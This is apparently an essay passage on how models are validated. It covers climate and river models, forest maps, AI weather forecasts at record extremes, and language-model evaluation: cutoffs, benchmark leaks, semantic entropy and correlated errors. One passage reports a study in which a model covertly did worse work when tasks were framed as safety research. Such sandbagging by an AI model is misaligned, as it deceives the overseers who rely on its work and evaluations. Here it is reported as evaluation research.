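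Climate modellers have long tried to find out which part of a model causes an error. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the modellers' successes at this are one reason physics-based climate models have earned trust. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing that a model passed a test, as the Swiss LSTMs did with a score of 0.84. Statistical understanding is knowing which inputs the output depends on, for example that a network predicts temperature near the ground mainly from temperatures higher up. Component-level understanding is knowing which part of the model caused a success or failure.

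The third kind is the most useful when a model is used beyond its data. If modellers trace an error to the formula for clouds, they can improve the formula, and they also know to be careful with other predictions that depend on clouds. They can't get this guidance from a test score for conditions the test didn't include. Statistical explanations can also be unreliable. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a study in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same model.

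They concede that climate models are understood only partly at the level of their components. The parts of a climate model constantly affect one another, so modellers often can't attribute a result to a single part, and a model can be right for the wrong reasons. They also argue from examples, and do not compare the later accuracy of well-understood models with that of models nobody understands.

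The Swiss experiment largely supports them. Anyone can calculate the LSTM's ceiling from its weights before a storm arrives, and the gates explain why its predictions flatten below that ceiling. But the problem was still hard to fix once the cause was known. When Baste and colleagues replaced the function that levels off with one that does not, training became unstable. A newer kind of LSTM with a differently designed input gate had an even lower ceiling of 66 mm.

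Language models are harder to understand in this way because nobody designed their features. A climate modeller knows what the cloud formula is for because someone wrote it for that purpose, whereas researchers label a language model's features after training, by looking at when they are active. Che and Li's results show that these labels can mislead, because a feature may track unknown names quite well and still contribute little to the refusals it seems to explain.

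Findings may not carry over from one language model to another either. Che and Li also tested broader directions that separate known from unknown names in Gemma and Llama, by swapping their natural values between matching questions. In Llama, giving a known-name question the value from an unknown-name question produced 89% of the normal difference in refusals, but the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Seemingly the same component thus behaves almost oppositely in the two models, so researchers would have to repeat the work for each new model, and only the developer can do that for a closed model.

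One advantage of language models is that researchers can rerun the same question thousands of times, changing a single internal value each time. Che and Li discovered the problem with the labels this way.

O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend building networks with understandable parts from the start, such as layers that force a climate network to conserve energy. The hybrid river model follows the same principle. A language model with a search tool is a loose equivalent. If it gives the wrong date for an election, the operator can check the search results to see whether the search missed the right page or the model misread it. This gives the operator component-level understanding of the system, although the language model itself remains opaque.

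## Tests on withheld periods, places and dates

A modeller can test a model without looking inside it by withholding some data from calibration and then comparing the model's predictions with them. How informative the test is depends on which data the modeller withholds. A river model calibrated on odd-numbered years will usually do well on even-numbered ones, because both sets contain a similar mix of wet and dry years. That result is reassuring if the next thirty years resemble the last thirty, but much less so if the climate is getting drier.

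### Klemeš's four tests

Klemeš dealt with this by matching test conditions as closely as possible to those in which people will use the model. Nicolle and colleagues list his four levels of testing, which the table pairs with typical uses.

| Test | Calibration data | Test data | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split-sample | One part of a river's record | Another part of the same record | Extending that record in a stable climate |
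| Proxy-basin | One catchment | A neighbouring catchment | Predicting a river that has no gauge |
| Differential split-sample | Wet years, for example | Dry years | Predicting the same river in a changed climate |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years in one catchment | Dry years in a neighbouring one | Predicting a river without a gauge in a changed climate |

Few hydrologists ran the differential split-sample test before the 2010s, although it is the obvious test to run before a climate study. Its main weakness is that a modeller can only use climate contrasts already in the record, and future climate change may be larger than any of them.

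### Every pair of ten-year periods

*Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* (Coron, Andréassian and colleagues, 2012) calibrates a model on each period in a record and tests it on every other period that shares no years with the first. An 18-year record, for example, contains 14 overlapping five-year periods, which give 90 tests. A modeller who picks the wet and dry periods by hand gets two or three comparisons and has to guess beforehand which feature of the climate matters. Coron and colleagues used ten-year periods, mostly from 1974 to 2006, in 216 catchments in south-east Australia. They ran three models with four to seven parameters each, and averaged about 125 tests per catchment.

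Errors from different decades are hard to compare, because a wet decade has more water to get wrong. They therefore also calibrated each model on the test period itself, to find the smallest error it could achieve there:

loss = (error with transferred parameters ÷ error with parameters calibrated on the test period) − 1

A loss of 0.2 means that the transferred parameters made the error 20% larger than it had to be. These are the typical losses:

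| Model | Similar rainfall in both periods | Calibration period 15% wetter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GR4J | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD | 20% | 30% |

Moving to a new decade increased the error by about a fifth even when average rainfall stayed the same, and a drier test period increased it further. Moving from dry to wet increased the error less than moving from wet to dry. Temperature showed no similar trend, probably because these rivers are limited by water and not by heat. Errors in average flow were also large, about 20% when rainfall differed by 10 to 20% and evaporative demand by 1 to 2%.

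The tests overlap heavily, so 125 of them contain much less information than 125 independent ones would, but they still show that the catchments behave very differently. On the Rose River, the simulations were similar whichever decade Coron and colleagues used for calibration. On Pranjip Creek, the simulations varied widely, and the wetter the calibration decade, the higher the simulated flow. Coron and colleagues could not find a characteristic that predicted how strongly a catchment would react, so a modeller can't infer how one river will react from the average for 216 others.

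### What a failed test says about the model

A model that fails on dry years may still be able to simulate them with different parameter values. Fowler and colleagues distinguish these values from the model's equations. Some values may fit the calibration years almost as well as the best-fitting ones and do far better in a drought.

They searched for such values in 86 Australian catchments with five models, 430 combinations in all. They defined each catchment's drought as its driest seven consecutive years. In over a quarter of the catchments, average flow during the drought was more than 70% below the average for the rest of the record. They measured fit with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines errors in timing, average and variability and equals 1 for a perfect match. On the Rocky River, on Kangaroo Island, a model calibrated on the non-drought years scored 0.84 in those years and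 0.58 in the drought, but the same equations with different parameter values scored above 0.8 in both periods.

With a pass mark of 0.7 in both periods, ordinary calibration failed in 282 combinations, but the search found values that passed in 155 of them. With a pass mark of 0.8, ordinary calibration failed in 347 combinations, and the search found passing values in 120. Fowler and colleagues call the failures where the search found passing values false negatives.

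The search used the drought data, so it shows that good parameter values existed, but not that anyone could have identified them before the drought. Fowler and colleagues do not recommend it for calibration. A water planner using the ordinarily calibrated model should still believe the failed test, because that model will do badly in a drought. A researcher should be more careful about rejecting the equations because of that test, since they performed well with other parameter values.

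*"Naïve" inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient* (Trotter, Saft and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adding the drought to the calibration data improves predictions, again with five models, in 155 catchments in the state of Victoria. The Millennium drought of 1997 to 2009 made up about 29% of the lengthened calibration record. Including it raised the median score for the drought years by only 0.012 on average, which closed about 2% of the gap to the same models calibrated on the drought alone. The models did badly even on years included in their calibration data, much as the Swiss neural networks could not reproduce floods from their own training data.

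All this recalibration is practical for a model with six parameters, but not for one that takes experts months to set up. The robustness assessment test of Nicolle and colleagues needs only a single simulation of at least 20 years. For each year, they calculate the percentage by which the simulated average flow is above or below the measured one. They then check whether this error rises or falls with the year's temperature, rainfall or humidity. If the error is higher in dry years than in wet ones, the model is a bad choice for a drier climate. In 21 French catchments, the trends closely matched those from Coron and colleagues' much longer procedure. The test doesn't strictly withhold any years, because the single calibration uses all of them, but one year has little influence on a long calibration.

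### Ecological maps and the distance to the test site

Ecologists have had a similar argument about withheld places. Two widely used maps of the carbon in tropical forests show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although the models behind both had good test results. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, attributed the conflict to the tests. The mapmakers had withheld randomly chosen squares, nearly all of which had close neighbours in the training data, and forest biomass is similar in places up to about 120 km apart.

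Ploton and colleagues measured the effect using surveys of 11.8 million trees in five countries, combined into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest on 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables and tested it twice, first holding out random tenths of the squares and then holding out whole clusters of squares.

| Method | Share of variation explained (R²) | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
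| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, random squares held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Random forest, whole clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | n/a | 82 |

They also tested the model after removing all training squares within a certain distance of each test square. With a gap of 50 km, R² was about 0.15, and beyond 100 km it was practically zero. A model trained only on map coordinates did about as well as the one with 36 variables, so the satellite and climate data had mostly served as an indirect indicator of location.

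Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that testing a model on withheld regions is too harsh. A map's accuracy is its average error over all its squares, many of which are close to a sample. Withholding whole regions tests the model only on squares far from any sample, where it does worst.

Their experiment used an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any new map made from samples of it. They drew 500 sample squares, built a map, estimated its error by each method, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. Random hold-outs estimated the error nearly correctly when the samples were spread across the whole area, but underestimated it when the samples were clustered. The spatial tests overestimated it for all three patterns.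 Checking the map at new sites chosen at random from the whole area was the only method that was right on average for every pattern.

The Amazon map was derived from satellite data, so these errors may differ in size in real forests. Sampling the randomly chosen sites would also require travelling to them, which is expensive in the Congo basin.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ploton and colleagues' samples were in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random hold-outs too optimistic for samples like that. Both results therefore imply that an R² of 0.53 was too high for the African map. How much lower it should be depends on how the map will be used, as Klemeš would have expected. Users need to know the error at the distances from surveyed plots where they will rely on the map, which are short for a forester filling in squares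 between plots and long for a government mapping an unsurveyed province.

### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models are trained on a few decades of past weather and forecast from today's conditions. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on weather beyond anything in their local records. They compared the forecasts with those from HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

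The training data covered 1979 to 2017, though the version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was also trained on data from 2018 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the 1979–2017 data for every land square outside Antarctica and every calendar month. Then they picked out the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can produce thousands of heat records at once.

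Averaged over 2020, all the AI models except Pangu-Weather beat HRES on temperature for most forecast lengths, and all three beat it on wind. On record-breaking cases, however, HRES had smaller errors for nearly all forecast lengths, and its lead was largest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as though their forecasts were softly capped near the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

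They acknowledge that selecting cases by their outcome is risky. If we check forecasts only on days when a record was broken, someone who predicts a record every day will look skilful. As a control, they instead selected cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, though this set of cases was much smaller. When they counted false alarms as well as misses, HRES was also better at predicting whether a record would be broken.

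Two replies appeared in October 2026. Both start from the fact that the three AI models are trained to give a single forecast with a small squared error, and that the best such forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 °C, and the record is 37. The best single forecast is 38. On days that beat the record by at least one degree (38 or 40), this forecast is on average one degree too low. On days that beat it by at least three degrees (40 only), the forecast is two degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast is the best possible by squared error and involves no extrapolation.

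HRES is a single run of a physics model, so it will sometimes forecast 40. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 80% of the cases that broke heat records in 2022, HRES was hotter than the average of the centre's own ensemble of physics-based runs. Wessel and colleagues therefore consider the original comparison unfair, and compared ensembles with ensembles. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind AI model that also produces an ensemble, the figure was 9 to 17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the figure for the physics-based ensemble to 9 to 16%, but the corrected ensemble still did worse than the AI models on most of Wessel and colleagues' other measures.

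*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year, using a score that covers only the part of the forecast beyond the old record and counts false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18 to 34% on heat and 34 to 41% on cold. Ten days ahead, they led by 2 to 10% on heat and 9 to 17% on cold. On wind two days ahead, three of the four beat the physics-based ensemble and the other was 29% worse.

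These results have weaknesses too. Most of the gain for heat came from fewer false alarms, and nearly all of it did for WeatherNext 2's forecasts two days ahead. Only 28 heat cases went far beyond the old records, and on those alone WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble, though this comparison again selects cases by outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the 2020 forecasts and found that the ranking on temperature could flip depending on which reconstruction of the weather they treated as the truth. It flipped even among heat records that both models had forecast correctly, so selecting cases differently does not resolve which model is better.

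I think the control in the April paper answers the charge of rewarding forecasters who cry wolf, but not the charge of comparing an average with a single run. -

The single forecasts that Zhang and colleagues tested understate record extremes, which matters to anyone who relies on them for warnings. This does not establish whether AI models in general can extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble, but the 2022 results for heat and cold are evidence against that. One outside scientist interviewed for *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) had already described the three models as an older generation.

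A local record is also not necessarily an extrapolation. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville, and the models learned from data covering the whole globe. A case is an extrapolation if its combination of predictor values is unlike those in the training data, and a list of broken records isn't enough to establish that.

Hurricane forecasts are a cleaner test in one way, because forecasters issue them before anyone knows the outcome. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reported that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm paths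 by up to 30% at five days, and roughly matched its forecasts of storm strength. These results are averages over storms, most of which break no records, so they show that the model handles new storms very well, but not how it would handle one stronger than any in its training data.

### Questions from after the knowledge cutoff

A language model's knowledge cutoff splits questions into earlier and later ones, much as a drought splits a river record. A model without search can't know who won an election held after its cutoff, so questions about later events test abstention more than accuracy. A programming problem, by contrast, contains everything needed to solve it. A model that solves problems from before its cutoff but fails on similar later ones has probably memorised some of the earlier solutions.

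For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected problems from three programming-contest websites, along with their publication dates, so that they could run a model once and plot its score by month. This is close to what Nicolle and colleagues do with rivers, with date in place of rainfall. The method still suits commercial models because nobody has to retrain them. Some of DeepSeek's coding models, now long out of date, did much worse on problems published on one of the sites, LeetCode, from September 2023 onwards, which suggests that earlier problems had been in their training text.

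A drop could also mean that the later problems were harder. Coron and colleagues could rule this out for rivers by calibrating the model on the test period to see the best it could do there. The nearest equivalent for language models is to compare several models with different training cutoffs. If all their scores drop in the same month, the problems probably got harder, but if each model's score drops after its own cutoff, memorisation is the better explanation.

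### Leaked problems

Another approach is to write new problems that match an old set. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that had been public since 2021. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops. So leaked problems had inflated some scores, but most of the affected models had still learned a good deal of arithmetic that carried over to the new problems.

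Leaks are harder to avoid when a test consists of real work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model has to fix a reported bug, and tests then check the fix. The projects' own fixes are on the web, where model developers collect training text. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). OpenAI reported that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on what a model can do.

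A new contest problem may be an old one with different names and numbers, so a recent date does not make it unfamiliar to a model. Similarly, a randomly chosen square of forest may be next to a surveyed one. To imitate Ploton and colleagues' test, developers would have to hold out whole families of similar problems, but they have no measure of similarity equivalent to distance in kilometres.

Wadoux and colleagues' advice is easier to follow. The company that runs a chatbot can draw a random sample from its log of questions and have experts check the answers. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy without anyone having to decide which questions are extrapolations. Like the guarantees from conformal prediction, the estimate holds only for the current mix of questions.

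### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also create a withheld period by training a model only on text from before a chosen date and testing it on anything later. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

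Economists use such models to test forecasts without hindsight. A model trained on recent text may predict the next day's share price from a 2015 news story simply by recalling what happened. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, each on text available up to a certain date, and used them to predict next-day returns from news. Relative to risk, trades based on these predictions did about as well as those based on a much larger Llama model trained on later text. They concluded that hindsight had given Llama only a modest advantage in this task.

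Old text is scarce, though. The historical models in *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues, 2025), with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, were trained on 80 billion tokens, one-fiftieth of the 4 trillion used for OLMo-2. If a model like that failed to derive general relativity, it might have been trained on too little text to be good at any physics. Success would be much more informative, provided that the training data contained nothing written after 1911. A modern preface in a scanned book from 1905 would be enough to invalidate the test.

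### The blurred cutoff

Each gauge reading has a date, so a hydrologist knows exactly which data a model was fitted to. The cutoff date of a language model's training text is much less clear. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predicted successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The version a model predicts best indicates how recent its knowledge of the subject is. The date of that version often differed considerably from the cutoff the developer had stated. One reason is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and another is that developers' software for removing duplicates misses copies with small changes.

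Training data also covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years, so a question about an event a month before the cutoff may have less support than its date suggests. Post-training can add newer material, and a search tool lets the model look up later events. It is safer to switch search off and leave a gap of several months on either side of the stated cutoff, as Ploton and colleagues left a gap around each test square.

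### Low scores that do not show missing knowledge

A language model's score depends on how the prompt is written, whereas a river model produces the same flow whenever it is given the same weather and starting conditions. A prompt that leaves something out, like the shorter one in Kimuya and colleagues' circuit experiment, can cause a failure by itself.

A model's effort can also vary with how a task is described. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in matched coding tasks when the prompt described the work as safety research, and about 16% when the prompt described the work as research on making models more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work.

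These are false negatives like those Fowler and colleagues found, where a system fails a test that it could have passed under other settings. Oreskes and colleagues argued that a modeller can conclude more from a mismatch than from a match. For language models the reverse is often true. A correct solution to a hard problem shows that the model can solve it, provided the solution was in neither its training text nor its input, but a model that fails may do better with a different prompt. Testers should therefore try several prompts, and vary the stated purpose of the work, before they conclude that a task lies beyond a model's support. An operator who will use one fixed prompt can rely on a low score from that prompt, because users will get the same poor answers.

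## Studies of agreement between repeated answers and between models

Testing a model on withheld data requires a known outcome. Nobody knows the temperature in 2100, and someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer. In such cases a modeller can still run an ensemble (several models, or several runs of one model) and see whether the results agree.

Disagreement is a warning because contradictory answers can't all be right. If one climate model predicts 2 °C of warming and another predicts 4 °C for the same emissions, at least one is off by 1 °C or more. If both predict 3 °C, both could still be that far off, because they may leave out the same process. An ensemble's spread reflects only the errors that differ between its members.

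### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate centres around the world run the same experiments in successive rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). One purpose of the fifth round, CMIP5, was to find out why models respond differently to similar influences, such as the same rise in greenhouse gases (Taylor et al., 2012). For a long time, scientists averaged the models with equal weights and used the spread as the measure of uncertainty, which is safe only if the models' errors are roughly independent.

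Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, compared how temperature and rainfall vary over space and time in climate models' control runs, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar models. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did models with versions of the same atmosphere component and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that the next generation matched observations better and no longer included the poorest models. But most of the new models were still strongly tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models.

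A standard formula gives the cost of such ties. If k models have errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 ÷ 5.5, or 1.8. A hundred such models are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

### The hot models

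The sixth round, CMIP6, included several models with an unusually high climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a Carbon Brief guest article by climate scientists, 18% of the models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. Yet a review of past temperatures, ancient climates and physical processes had found that the sensitivity was very likely between 2.2 and 4.9 °C. Studies also found that the hottest models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age had trouble reproducing its climate.

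Weighting all models equally, a custom known as "model democracy", would have let the hot models pull up the average. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead based its warming projections on methods that used the observed temperature record and the narrower range of sensitivity. Its projected warming by 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the emissions scenario.

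Scientists kept using the hot models for some purposes. Carbon Brief explains that researchers can compare models when each reaches a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, whatever the year. A hot model reaches 2 °C too early, but its rainfall at that level may be as realistic as any other model's. Future drought in south-western North America, for example, is very uncertain but has little to do with a model's sensitivity. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) treats the episode as a case of judging models by whether they are adequate for a particular use. It also points out that the hot models had done well on a range of other measures, and that their developers considered them at least as good as earlier models.

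The spread alerted scientists to a problem, but they needed outside evidence to decide which models to trust. If all the models had simulated too much warming, they would have disagreed less, but the temperature record would still have been evidence against them.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Anyone can get an ensemble from a single language model by asking it the same question repeatedly, because the software normally picks each next word partly at random. The answers should agree if the training text repeats the fact many times. If the text lacks the fact, the model may spread its probability over many plausible answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday.

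Comparing the answers word for word would raise false alarms, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. They sample ten answers to a question. Another program then checks, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other, and puts those that do in the same group. Finally, they calculate the entropy of the groups:

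entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and seven answers mean 1921, two mean 1923 and one means 1931. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten answers mean 1921, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. The truth doesn't enter into the calculation, so ten answers of 1921 score 0 even if the bridge opened in 1923.

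This simple version needs only the answers. The main version weights the groups by the model's probabilities, and the two performed about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutant protein and sometimes a different one with nearly the same name. The researchers say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

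Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different collection from the test questions. Semantic entropy has an advantage over detectors that learn from hidden-state distances because it needs no labelled examples, and so has no training set of its own to extrapolate from.

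Grouping answers by meaning can fail, though. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in some answers and 1 October 1998 in others, the method treated these as different in meaning and flagged a correct answer.

### Later evaluations

The 2024 results came from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with a separate test on biographies by GPT-4. More recent evaluations on newer small models gave mixed results. These are AUROCs for semantic entropy from *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026):

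| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | BioASQ (biomedical research) | MedicalQA (medicine) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.06, so small differences mean little. But the drop from trivia to medicine is large for Llama and Qwen. A warning would be most useful on the medical questions, because the two models got fewer than a quarter of them right.

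On the test collection in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, while the best run of a detector that combines it with 30 other measurements scored 0.825. These differences between tests fit the wider comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, in which the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak.

Some of the missed errors are exact repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B answered questions from a general-knowledge collection ten times each, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical all ten times. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. This may help when a model is guessing, but not when it has firmly learned a false fact, because it is then not uncertain.

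### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) divided a model's errors into those it repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 extra samples and those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two question collections, but its AUROCs for the repeated errors were 0.36 to 0.54.

The low scores follow largely from the definition. Repeated errors have zero or near-zero entropy, while some right answers vary a little, so entropy tends to rank the errors as safer. Two other results are more informative. As models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion, varying errors became much rarer, but repeated errors did not, and may have increased slightly. If that trend continued in later models, this method would miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Classifiers trained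 on hidden states also did worse on repeated errors, though still well above chance.

A model can repeat an error that has no support in its training data. For example, a model might answer "Helsinki" ten times when asked where an obscure person with a Finnish name was born, because that is the best guess for any Finn. The ten identical answers would then reflect general information about Finland rather than any information about the person.

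A repeated error does not show that the model lacks the fact, either. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They classified these as certain or uncertain using measures that included semantic entropy, setting the threshold where it best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classified as certain, depending on the model and the measure.

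Any imperfect threshold will put some errors on the wrong side, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions caused confident errors after a different introduction, about two students taking a test. For one Mistral model on trivia questions, 28% of the questions that caused a confident error after either introduction did so after both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors, so these errors are not just noise. The student introduction is an odd test because, unlike the child's request, it says that most students get at most three questions out of four right, and a model might answer as a mediocre student would.

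Like the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK", these errors lie within the model's support, because it had just answered the same questions correctly.

### Hard questions and reasoning models

In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants from a graduate computing course each put a selection of hard questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model that wrote out its reasoning was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases.

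The newer Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern in a small test on 48 of the questions, with ten samples each. It reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Ding acknowledges that some of the answer keys may be faulty, so the true error rates could be lower.

Part of the agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the smaller GPT-4.1 model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both models tested chose D too rarely regardless of its content. An operator can remove this false agreement by shuffling the options between samples. Rewording the question may serve the same purpose for free-text questions.

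Reasoning before an answer could make a model's errors either more or less varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so the network is identical in both conditions. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If five of the eight answers are wrong, three of them "12" and two of them "15", the chance is

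(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.4

With reasoning on, this chance was higher in all ten comparisons (two models on five tests). For the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so the harder problems left over don't fully explain the increase.

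Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A user is therefore much better off with reasoning switched on, but when a reasoning model does make a mistake, asking again is less likely to reveal it.

Developers often take the most common of several answers as the final one, a method called self-consistency. On the competition mathematics problems, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Voting can therefore improve answers on average even when agreement is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Althoubi tried weighting the votes by various measures of confidence, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat the plain vote.

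### Different models with the same wrong answer

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a second model, even from another company, may not be an independent check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, on average across all pairs, against 33% if they had picked at random. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

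Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different developers and designs.

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because question writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, which people also choose. Faulty answer keys may also increase agreement. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is recorded as making the same error, and such questions make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. This could explain some of the extra agreement among accurate models, though probably not all of it.

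In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. On the first of three test sets, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula used above for climate models gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent votes. The other two test sets gave 2.4 and 2.5. For human annotators, the same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8. This comparison somewhat favours people, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, so a misreading shared by most people did not count as an error.

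Voting between models therefore brought little benefit. The first row below comes from 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows come from Kohli.

| Test | Number of models | Majority vote right | Best single model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
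| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The 15 models in the Colombian test were right 75% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote could not identify it. Comparing voting with the best single model is slightly unfair to voting, since finding the best model requires knowing the right answers.

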